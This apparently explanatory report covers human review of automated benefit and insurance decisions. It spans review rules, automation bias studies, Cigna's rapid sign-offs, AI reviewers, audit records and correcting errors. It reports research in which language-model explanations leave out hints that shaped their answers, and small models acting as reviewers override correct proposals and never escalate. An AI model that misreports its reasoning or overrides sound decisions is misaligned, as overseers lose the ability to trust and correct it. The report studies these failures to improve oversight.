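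The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, requires one of a company's clinicians to review a request before the company refuses it as medically unjustified. The clinician must confirm that the request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. The instructions for approvals contain no such requirement. If a company approves only part of a request, the rest goes through the procedure for refusals.

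Reviewing refusals first makes sense because a patient may miss necessary treatment and appeals correct few wrongful refusals. In WISeR, a company can also earn a share of the estimated savings when it refuses a request that doesn't meet the criteria, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*.

CMS tries to limit this incentive. It audits the companies, reduces payments for inaccurate or late decisions, and doesn't pay for a refusal that a company reverses on resubmission or that the patient or doctor gets overturned on appeal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, but the company gets only one payment per patient for each treatment. These safeguards help, but the clinician who must confirm a refusal still works for a company that profits from it.

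A company can also dismiss a request for treatment without a clinician's review if information such as the patient's Medicare number is missing or invalid. Nobody then considers whether the treatment is necessary. If software misread a valid number, the doctor would have to submit a new request while the patient waited.

Doctors may skip prior authorization and send in a claim after treatment. CMS says a clinician reviews each of these claims, whether it is paid or denied. But if the records don't arrive within 45 days, Medicare's contractor denies the claim. A fault that lost the records could therefore cause a denial with no medical review. Upturn alleged a similar problem with lost documents in Medicaid.

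A rule that sends only refusals to review leaves wrongful approvals undetected, and these may be most of the errors. At the hypothetical agency, reviewing every refusal would correct 32 errors but leave all 120 wrongful approvals. Some would be overpayments that the agency later tries to recover from people who have already spent the money. In health care, a wrongful approval can lead to unnecessary surgery. If that did $10,000 of harm, an approval would need only a 0.25% chance of being wrong to justify review, so the case for leaving approvals unreviewed is much weaker for surgery than for small benefit payments.

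The rule also has to define a refusal. The definition should include any decision that gives someone less than they applied for, so that it covers people wrongly enrolled in a limited programme such as Michigan's Plan First.

If each refusal needs a $20 review and an approval doesn't, operators may also try to save money by approving doubtful cases or dismissing requests as incomplete. WISeR's payments for refusals counter this incentive, but other programmes may have nothing to offset it. An agency that requires review only for refusals should therefore spot-check both approvals and dismissals.

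### AI flags and risk scores in US food assistance

The choice of cases also affects what reviewers must do with each file. In November 2026, Chohlas-Wood compared two ways to direct reviewers in the US food-benefit programme SNAP. A statistical risk model ranks whole cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and staff then search parts of each file. An AI system instead reads every file and flags specific discrepancies. With both methods, the review happens before payment.

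The simulation used quality-control records from the 2024 fiscal year, in which auditors had already identified the errors. Chohlas-Wood trained the risk model on the two previous years. No AI system read any case files. The simulation instead created flags at random, using these assumptions:

| | AI flags | Risk-based review |
|---|---|---|
| **Time for each check** | 5 minutes per flag | 10 minutes per part of the file |
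| **Chance that a reviewer corrects an error that is there** | 80% | 50% |
| **Errors within reach** | Those visible in the file | Any error in the parts checked |
| **Limits of the signal** | Flags 80% of visible errors, and 20% of flags are false | Doesn't show where the error is |

A third strategy combined the two. Reviewers checked all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searched the unflagged cases.

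The simulation covered the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia. In 27 of these, the error rate started at 6% or more, the level at which states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. AI flags alone brought 19 of the 27 below 6%, risk-based review brought 25, and combining the two brought 26. Where both risk-based review and the combination brought the rate below 6%, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

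Reviewing the cases that AI flagged worked well where most errors were visible in the file. In California, this reached the target with about a tenth of the staff time that risk-based review needed. In Massachusetts, too few errors were visible to reach the target, so staff also had to search unflagged cases.

The cost rule helps explain the gap. At the simulation's labour cost of $30 an hour, a five-minute flag check costs $2.50 and has a 64% chance of correcting an error (0.8 × 0.8), so each correction costs about $4. A ten-minute search costs $5. If one in ten searched parts contained an error and reviewers corrected half of those errors, each correction would cost $100.

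Much of this advantage depends on the assumed correction rates. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of ordinary searches from 50% to 80%, risk-based review cost only 2.8 times as much as the combination, and both reached the target in all 27 places. When reviewers corrected only 60% of flagged errors instead of 80%, AI flags alone reached the target in 17 places and the combination in 24.

Better risk scores helped less than one might expect. Even when the scores identified exactly which cases contained errors, risk-based review cost three times as much as the combination, because reviewers still had to find what was wrong in each case.

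A flag can also draw attention away from the rest of the file. Under the combined strategy, reviewers checked only the flagged items in flagged cases, so other errors in those files remained. This was one reason the District of Columbia missed the target. When reviewers also searched the unflagged parts of these files, the strategy met the target in all 27 places but usually cost more.

The costs include only reviewers' time, not building the AI system or correcting the errors it finds. The simulation also can't show whether either method would prevent wrongful refusals, because SNAP's quality-control sample leaves them out. A state could test the idea by comparing real AI flags with independent reviews of the same files and then timing reviewers in a pilot.

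### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

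Human intervention under these exceptions might not come until after the decision has taken effect. A lender could therefore comply with Article 22 and still make silent errors, correcting them only for customers who complained. The EU was still negotiating changes to the GDPR in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used to assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system. For most of these systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so human review is closer to an optional override than a required step.

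These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July, amended the AI Act to postpone them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that control access to essential services. The National Law Review gives the same date and lists credit assessment among the uses affected.

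Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess each system before using it and assign it one of four impact levels, based on how serious its effects could be and how easily they could be reversed. Systems at the two lower levels may make decisions without direct human involvement, but at the two higher levels a person must make the final decision, regardless of the system's confidence score.

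The level applies to the whole system, so a low-impact system may still decide an unusual case in which an error would do great harm. A department could require review of such cases by adding its own conditions, such as missing evidence or a risk that someone will lose their home.

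## Checking that reviewers catch the errors sent to them

An agency can satisfy a legal duty of human review and still correct few errors. The running example has assumed that reviewers correct 80% of the 450 wrong determinations the system flags each month. The outcome is much worse if they correct only 40%:

| | Catch rate of 80% | Catch rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged errors that reviewers correct** | 360 | 180 |
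| **Flagged errors that reviewers miss** | 90 | 270 |
| **Silent errors** | 150 | 150 |
| **Wrong decisions that take effect** | 240 | 420 |

The silent error rate is 1.5% in both columns, so an agency that tracked only that figure wouldn't notice the difference.

If reviewers also change 10% of the 1,050 sound determinations to wrong ones (*wrongful overrides*), they create 105 new errors. With a catch rate of 40%, reviewing 1,500 cases would then prevent a net total of only 75 wrong decisions. The catch rate alone is a poor measure, because a reviewer who reversed every determination would catch every error.

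### Why reviewers miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning from it, without enough checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. A flag can also lead to an omission. An officer alerted to a missing payslip may find it and approve the case without noticing that the applicant is in the wrong category.

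Expertise offers reviewers limited protection against wrong advice from automated systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced the accuracy of both experienced and inexperienced radiologists. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, despite 20 hours of training in AI literacy. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

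Reviewers may also have too little time. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff check requests for default judgment, in which a company asks to win a debt case because the debtor hasn't responded. They have about four minutes per request to check more than a dozen requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a random sample of 92 requests. The court had granted all 92, although 6 had defects that should have prevented any judgment. With only six defective requests, all missed, the true catch rate could still be as high as about 39%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. These reviews involved no AI, so automation bias can't explain the misses.

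Errors are harder to notice when they are rare. If the agency reviewed all its unflagged refusals, 4% of which are wrong, a reviewer would see 24 correct refusals for every wrong one and could start approving refusals out of habit.

Some reviewers can't find the error however hard they look. A summary may leave out the document that contradicts it, or the reviewer may lack the necessary skill, as HMRC feared its temporary staff did with payroll records. Others see the error but don't feel free to act. The EDPS points out that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right.

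### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The best-known field evidence that officials can resist a faulty system comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers at its child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that used administrative records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was scored 18 or higher, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

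A technical fault then caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions, using 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers investigated 66% of calls marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests the workers' extra concern was justified. Scores that were too high made little difference except in the top band.

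These percentages aren't catch rates, because the county had no control group and the corrected score is another prediction, not a reference decision. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, and workers may not have noticed any fault. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they could reach their own view of the case whatever the tool displayed.

That independence is probably the most useful lesson for an agency. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers' access to the original data was a key factor, as was their experience making these decisions before the tool existed. They leave open whether people hired later would do as well.

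*Better Together?* (2025) reports a later child protection experiment involving 4,681 families. For a randomly chosen set of these families, teams could consult an algorithm in addition to their usual information. Giving teams this access halved disparities in harm to children by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status. This is good evidence for combining officials with an algorithm, but it doesn't show how often the teams caught a wrong score.

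### Caseworkers who receive wrong advice

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, measured this more directly. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles and asked each 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. A control group of 31 answered without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers had decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

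For the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, these were the shares of right answers:

| | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 35 questions** | 38% | 18.5% | 73% |
| **Easy questions (4)** | 75% | 30% | 85% |
| **Hard questions (20)** | 22% | 13% | 68% |

With a wrong suggestion, caseworkers did slightly worse than random guessing, which would give 20% to 25%. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on the easy questions, most of which caseworkers could have answered alone. Caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one, as the correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. The median time per question was about 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without, so suggestions didn't free up time for checking.

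Caseworkers in the experiment also gave a wrong answer 27% of the time when the suggestion was right. If the agency's reviewers performed like this, they would correct 83 of the 450 flagged errors and turn about 285 of the 1,050 correct determinations into errors. About 800 wrong decisions would take effect each month, compared with 600 if nobody reviewed anything.

Real reviewers should do much better than that. Gosciak and colleagues chose difficult questions, asked participants not to look anything up, and tested people who help clients apply for benefits, not the officials who decide the applications. But an agency that gives reviewers a recommendation and no documents would recreate some of these conditions.

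Wrongful overrides are a concern in courts too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes frequent overrides and cites a study in which only some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Overrides may also treat people unequally. In the sentencing research cited in the review, age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice.

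Better access to evidence seems to help reviewers. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant based on the language model GPT-4.1. It checks each legal requirement in a debt case and links its recommendation to passages in the original filings. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant, after 80 minutes of training. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes per case.

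| Type of defect | Defective cases caught, without → with AI | Sound cases wrongly rejected, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Should prevent judgment** | 73% → 82% | 18% → 9% |
| **Should reduce the amount** | 61% → 94% | 7% → 9% |
| **Needs an amended filing** | 86% → 89% | 31% → 18% |

Average accuracy on each requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, and students worked about 26% faster. The assistant therefore reduced wrongful rejections as well as missed defects in two of the three groups. But only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have prevented judgment, so the rise in the catch rate from 73% to 82% is a difference of one review.

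Students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes, though they sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. The experiment doesn't show whether court staff with four minutes a case would check the links as carefully. It also doesn't show how much the links helped, because no group used the assistant without them.

### Reviews lasting about a second

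In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the patient's diagnosis with a list of conditions for which Cigna would cover the test or treatment. According to former employees, doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and one former doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

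At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At the Los Angeles court's four minutes each, they would take 20,000.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said the process, called PxDx, was simple code matching for about 50 low-cost procedures and used neither AI nor an algorithm. It said the review denied nobody care because it happened after treatment, that Cigna automatically paid most of the claims, and that PxDx refusals were under 1% of its total claims.

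The speed alone doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, because a doctor might have had nothing to add when the billing codes settled the question. They didn't settle it for Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to pay for as medically unnecessary. The test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and van Terheyden got it overturned only by going to an outside reviewer, seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that 5% of people would appeal such refusals.

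If nobody opened the files, an agency or insurer shouldn't count the signatures as reviews when it calculates its silent error rate. Whether Cigna's process broke the law is still in dispute. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of a lawsuit to continue, including a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to members, according to MLex's *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI* (2025). Courthouse News explains that a ruling at that stage doesn't decide whether the claims are true. Cigna (2025) denied the allegations in its answer to the court.

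Workload targets can also discourage reviewers who check carefully. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who checked refusals that nurses had prepared. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a refusal. She said that managers told her to work faster or risk losing her job. Cigna replied that it doesn't allow doctors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation and expects thorough, independent reviews, according to the copy of the article republished by PNHP, a US doctors' group.

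### Showing evidence for several answers

An agency can also change what reviewers see. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with 450 members of the public who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network. Participants had to choose which provision of German law a post violated. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a short explanation, another saw AI arguments for and against several provisions with none selected in advance, and a third had no AI help. Each person with AI help received correct help on one illegal post and misleading help on another.

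| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers when the AI was wrong** | 46% | 74% |
| **Right answers when the AI was right** | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| **Median time when the AI was right** | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The gain of 28 percentage points is large, especially because the misleading version argued more strongly for the wrong provision than for the others. The gain was greatest when the wrong provision was close to the right one.

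The loss of 4.7 points when the AI was right could be due to chance. If it is real, the best display depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let e be that share. Showing several answers produces more right decisions when

0.28 × e > 0.047 × (1 − e), or e > about 14%

About 30% of the agency's flagged determinations are wrong, so on these figures its reviewers should see arguments for several answers. If they reviewed all 10,000 cases, only 6% of which are wrong, showing them a single suggestion would work slightly better. The participants in this experiment were not trained officials, so an agency would need to repeat it with its own staff before relying on the 14%.

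The display didn't improve participants' written reasons. When the AI suggested a provision that was too broad, 92% of those who saw several arguments chose a severe action, such as removing the post, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion. This difference could be due to chance.

### Auditing errors in pairs

A reviewer can correct a system's error only by reaching a different answer. Amoei and colleagues therefore propose a *paired-error audit*, which measures how often people and a model get the same cases wrong. Clinicians first record their own decision without seeing the model's. The model then decides from the same information, and evaluators compare both with a reference decision. Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

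| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| **Clinician wrong** | 8.0% | 1.5% |

Clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases. Both are actually wrong in 1.5%, about twice that, so cases that are hard for the model tend to be hard for the clinician too.

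In the table, the model is wrong in 7.5% of cases, including 6.0% where the clinician is right. Clinicians could therefore catch 80% of the model's errors by relying on their own judgement. They could catch 90.5% if their errors were independent of the model's. The audit records clinicians' judgements before they see the model's answer, so it doesn't capture automation bias, which would lower both figures. For this reason, Amoei and colleagues recommend repeating the audit with clinicians who use the model.

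Overall accuracy doesn't show whether clinicians would catch a model's errors. Two models may each be right 90% of the time, while one fails on cases that clinicians also get wrong and the other fails on cases they find easy.

The audit needs many cases because shared errors are rare. Amoei and colleagues suggest about 1,000 as a minimum for detecting a serious harm that occurs in 1% of cases, but showing that errors are close to independent takes far more. In their example, a site adopts the model only if the confidence interval for shared errors lies below 1.2 times the rate expected under independence. A pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. With 1,000 cases, the pair would average about seven shared errors, but the interval is so wide that the pair could pass only with two or fewer.

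Few agencies have the resources to make 20,000 reference decisions. A smaller audit can still reveal a serious overlap, and the cases in the bottom right cell show what kinds of error reviewers are likely to miss. Amoei and colleagues know of no site that has published such an audit of its own clinicians and model.

### AI reviewers

If human reviewers are scarce, an agency may want a model judge to correct wrong determinations as well as flag them. The model can be influenced by the answer it is checking, much as a person can. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model listed all of a clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, but 3% when it answered first.

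An AI reviewer that can change decisions can also turn correct decisions into wrong ones. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, as reviewers. Each task offered seven policy options. The right choice was the one with the greatest overall benefit among those that respected a fixed limit protecting one party.

Ali compared two rules for using the same review. With *broad override*, the reviewer's recommendation became final. With an *evidence gate*, it took effect only if the reviewer cited figures, confirmed by software, showing that the original proposal broke the limit and the replacement didn't.

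With broad override, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. The evidence gate prevented all of these replacements without reducing the number of limit-breaking proposals that the reviewers fully repaired. But it also blocked every improvement to proposals that respected the limit without being the best option. This did little harm in the policy tasks. In a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects within a budget, it reduced the share of these proposals that ended up right by 51 percentage points for Qwen and 87.5 for Mistral.

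Ali then let the reviewers choose between keeping a proposal, replacing it and escalating it. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals but also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct ones. Neither model escalated any proposal, so an agency shouldn't assume that a model will escalate just because the form offers that option.

A more detailed review form didn't reliably help. When reviewers also had to copy out the overall benefit figure for the option they recommended, Qwen's correct results under broad override fell from 23 to 17 out of 288. Mistral's rose from 24 to 34, but more of its choices broke the limit, and the software couldn't read 38 of its responses.

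The experiments used small models and artificial tasks, and stronger models would probably turn fewer correct decisions into wrong ones. Still, an agency can adopt the evidence gate cheaply. It could let an AI reviewer correct a refusal only when software can confirm the mistake, for example by checking that the recorded income is below the legal limit, and send every other disagreement to a person. The gate can't detect a false record, because it checks the reviewer's evidence against that same record.

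### A test for reviewers

An agency can measure its own reviewers by adding cases with known answers to their normal work. A test at the hypothetical agency could go like this:

1. **Collect the cases.** Take 100 wrong and 230 sound determinations with settled reference decisions. About 30% are then wrong, as in the real queue. Spread over six months, they add 55 cases a month, or less than 4% more work.
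2. **Use realistic errors.** Include false records, outdated rules, wrong categories and persuasive but mistaken summaries. Mark separately any error that reviewers couldn't discover from the evidence available to them.
3. **Hide the test, but not the policy.** Tell reviewers that test cases exist without saying which ones they are. Make sure that the software can't put a test determination into effect.
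4. **Vary what reviewers see first.** In a random half of the cases, hide the system's determination until the reviewer has recorded an answer. If reviewers do worse on the wrong determinations when they see them first, the difference is a direct measure of automation bias.
5. **Record what happens.** Note whether the reviewer corrected the error, missed it, changed a sound determination or asked for help. Record the time spent and whether the reviewer opened the original documents.
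6. **Find the cause and test again.** Change the workload, the evidence, the training or the reviewers' authority, depending on which seems to be at fault, and repeat the test with new cases.

If reviewers correct 80 of the 100 errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 71% to 87%, or between 320 and 390 of the 450 flagged errors in the real queue. If they wrongly change 5 of the 230 sound determinations, the 95% interval for the rate of wrong changes is about 0.9% to 5%, or between 10 and 52 new errors a month. These results are precise enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 40%, but not to rank individual reviewers.

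The recorded times help the agency set the workload. Suppose its reviewers have 100 hours a month, enough to spend four minutes on each of the 1,500 flagged cases. In the test, they catch 40% of errors at that speed and 80% when they have ten minutes. They could instead spend ten minutes on each of the 600 most doubtful cases. If those contained 270 of the 450 errors, reviewers would correct 216 errors instead of 180, and total wrong decisions would fall from 420 to 384. But the other 900 cases, with their 180 errors, would take effect without review, so silent errors would rise from 150 to 330. Hiring more reviewers would be better still, since 250 hours a month would allow ten minutes for every flagged case.

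Extra time won't help if reviewers notice errors but don't correct them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that when managers measure how many cases people complete, overriding the system should not harm reviewers' careers. It also recommends requiring reviewers to give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the system, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

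Test cases contain only errors that somebody already knows about. Test cases for Australia's system, for example, couldn't have included its unlawful cancellations before lawyers noticed the problem. Someone outside the review team who knows the current law should therefore re-decide a random sample of the real cases in which reviewers agreed with the system.

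## Keeping records that let errors be found and reversed

When someone finds a wrong decision, the agency has to work out who else the same fault affected and correct their cases. Both tasks require a good *audit record*, which stores a case's inputs, steps, versions, determination and reviews.

### What the record should contain

The hypothetical agency pays some people a disability supplement of $600 a month, which they renew once a year. Here is the record of one invented renewal that ended in a silent error:

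| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Inputs as received** | Claimant uploaded a renewal form and a doctor's letter on 2 March (original files kept) |
| **Sources consulted** | Payroll register: answered, no earnings. Document store: no answer after 30 seconds, 4 March, 02:10 |
| **Versions** | Rules 7.3; language model release of 12 November; instructions 18 |
| **Output of each step** | Model's summary: "No current medical evidence." Rule 114, evidence less than a year old: not met |
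| **Determination** | Stop the supplement from 1 April |
| **Flag decision** | No flag. Confidence 96%, threshold 90%. Missing-document check passed, because it looks only for the result "not found" |
| **Review before effect** | None |
| **Notice** | Agency posted a letter on 5 March; it came back undelivered on 16 March |
| **Later review** | 14 April, after a phone call. Officer 27 opened the doctor's letter at 10:42 and restored the supplement at 10:51 |

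The letter had arrived two days before the decision, but the document store didn't respond, and the language model summarised the missing response as a lack of evidence. Without the entry for the failed lookup, the file would look as if the claimant had sent nothing.

The flag entry matters even though the system raised no flag, because a log of only raised flags would not show that the missing-document check had run and had treated a timeout as a successful search.

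Each review needs its own timestamped entries in the log. Cognitive Core, a system Seck tested on insurance appeals, gives each review one of nine states, such as "assigned", "under review", "approved" and "timed out", and logs every change. This lets an auditor tell a reviewer's refusal from a missed deadline. The timestamps would also show which reviews were too short for anyone to have read the file.

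Another organisation may hold some of the facts. In Australia, employment service providers record whether job seekers missed an appointment without a valid reason, and Services Australia later decides on penalties. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that providers gave Services Australia too little information about people's circumstances for those decisions. It recommended that the employment department help providers keep better records.

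### Hash chains

An agency that investigates its own mistakes has a motive to tidy up its records, so outsiders need a way to tell whether it has done so. A *hash* is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same hash, and with SHA-256, a widely used hash function, changing one letter produces a completely different one. A *hash chain* includes each entry's hash in the calculation of the next:

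h_i = SHA-256(h_{i−1} ‖ c_i)

Here c_i is the text of entry i, h_{i−1} is the previous entry's hash, and ‖ joins the two end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value, h₀.

SHA-256 is too long to work out by hand, but a toy version shows how the chain behaves. Start from 0. For each entry, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the entry and keep the last three digits:

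| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seconds spent waiting for the document store: 30 | 7 × 0 + 30 = 30 | 030 |
| 2. Number of the rule applied: 114 | 7 × 30 + 114 = 324 | 324 |
| 3. Monthly payment stopped: 600 | 7 × 324 + 600 = 2,868 | 868 |

Suppose someone changes the 30 to 0 to hide the timeout. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 000, 114 and 398, none of which match the stored hashes. If someone deletes the second entry instead, the last hash becomes 7 × 30 + 600 = 810, which doesn't match either. The toy function is easy to defeat, because anyone can find another set of numbers whose last hash is 868. There is no published practical way to do this with SHA-256.

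A person who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recalculate every later hash. They can also cut off the last few entries, since what remains is a valid shorter chain. The agency should therefore regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor.

It must also document exactly how it calculates the hashes. Seck's paper gives two different starting values for Cognitive Core: 64 zeros in the design description and a short text phrase in the code description. An auditor who used the wrong one would find a mismatch at the first entry, even if nobody had altered the log.

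A valid chain doesn't show that the decision was right or that the entries are true. In the example, the chain would preserve the model's false statement that there was no current medical evidence. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, all 540 logs of changes to the simulated credit rule passed verification, probably including those from runs in which the changes made the rule worse.

### Rerunning an old decision

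An agency with fixed rules can rerun an old decision and get the same result if it has kept the inputs, the rules and any reference tables. Rerunning may not reproduce a decision made with a hosted language model, which another company runs on its computers. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* lists reasons why identical instructions might produce a different answer later: the provider may have changed the model, the settings that control randomness may have changed, or a database that the model consults may return different data.

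To compensate, the paper recommends fixing the model version and its settings, storing the responses from every tool, and using *canary probes*, which are test prompts that the agency sends regularly to detect changes in the model from changes in its answers. If a new version decided 2% of cases differently, a set of 100 probes would contain at least one changed answer about 87% of the time, assuming the model otherwise answers each probe consistently. The paper's simulation used no language model, so it provides no evidence of how well these measures work.

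Fixing the model version helps only while the provider still offers that version, so the agency should also store the complete text it sent to the model and the complete reply. An investigator can then see what happened without rerunning the model. To work out what the decision should have been, a reviewer needs the original inputs and the law that applied at the time, but not the model.

### Why the model's explanation may mislead

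Seck argues that the record should contain reasoning as it occurred, not a summary that somebody wrote afterwards. When Cognitive Core chooses its own next step, it logs the choice and the stated reason before the step runs. This prevents anyone from inventing a justification later, but the stated reason may still have had little to do with the choice. The same is true of the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer.

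In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Both models date from early 2025, and the percentages may differ for current models.

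A model can also write a sound analysis and then give a decision that doesn't follow from it, as both baselines did in one of Seck's insurance appeals. Seck also cites work by Gu and colleagues on 3,600 medical cases, in which key evidence sometimes came up early in a discussion among models but dropped out before the final answer. An auditor who reads only the analysis in such a record could wrongly conclude that the decision was based on it.

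Demanding more explanation may not help, because a more detailed review form brought no reliable improvement in Ali's experiment with AI reviewers. An investigator can better learn what drove a decision by changing one input and running the case again several times. If the supplement continues when the investigator supplies the doctor's letter, and stops when they remove it, the missing letter was probably the cause. The investigator can test for a suspected bias in the same way, for example by changing only the claimant's postcode.

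### How long to keep it

From December 2027, *Article 12* of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems used for benefit and credit decisions to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the database searched and the people who verified the result. A benefits system could therefore comply without recording why it did not flag a case.

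Article 19, in the copy published by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* text places the same duty on organisations that use the systems. Under both articles, other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period, and financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires. The European Union's amendments of July 2026 did not change the wording of the three articles.

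Both duties cover only logs that the organisation controls, so an agency that uses a supplier's hosted system should make sure its contract gives it access to the logs. Article 26 also requires users to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. Users with reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it must suspend it and inform the supplier and the regulator. The Act applies only to AI systems, so an agency that relies on ordinary eligibility rules or record matching may have no logging duty under it.

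Six months is far too short a time to keep logs for finding silent errors. Australia's lawyers raised the problem with job seekers' cancellations 17 months after the law had changed. If the government had deleted its logs after six months, it would have lost the logs for the first 11 months of unlawful decisions. An agency should keep records for as long as people can appeal or claim compensation, and for as long as it can demand money back. If it must delete personal details sooner, it may still be able to keep the versions, lookup results and outcomes needed to measure a fault.

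### The look-back

A look-back starts from one known error and ends when the agency has put right every case with the same cause. For the stopped disability supplement, it could go like this:

1. **Find the shared cause.** Compare the records of known errors. In this one, the document store timed out and the missing-document check ignored it.
2. **Stop the rule.** Block every refusal or stopped payment that follows a failed lookup. Do this as soon as there is serious doubt, without waiting for a full explanation.
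3. **Find all the affected cases.** Search the records for every determination that followed a timeout. Suppose there are 60, of which 40 stopped a payment. Re-decide a random sample of cases outside the search too, in case the fault is wider than it looks.
4. **Restore payments before asking for proof.** Resume the 40 payments and pay the arrears, then check whether each person is entitled to the money.
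5. **Notify people.** Tell them what the agency decided and when, what went wrong, how much it is paying them and how to dispute the amount. Telephone anyone whose letter came back.
6. **Compensate them.** Cover further losses, such as late fees and interest on loans.
7. **Add the cause to the tests.** Make a document-store timeout a permanent test that each new version must pass.

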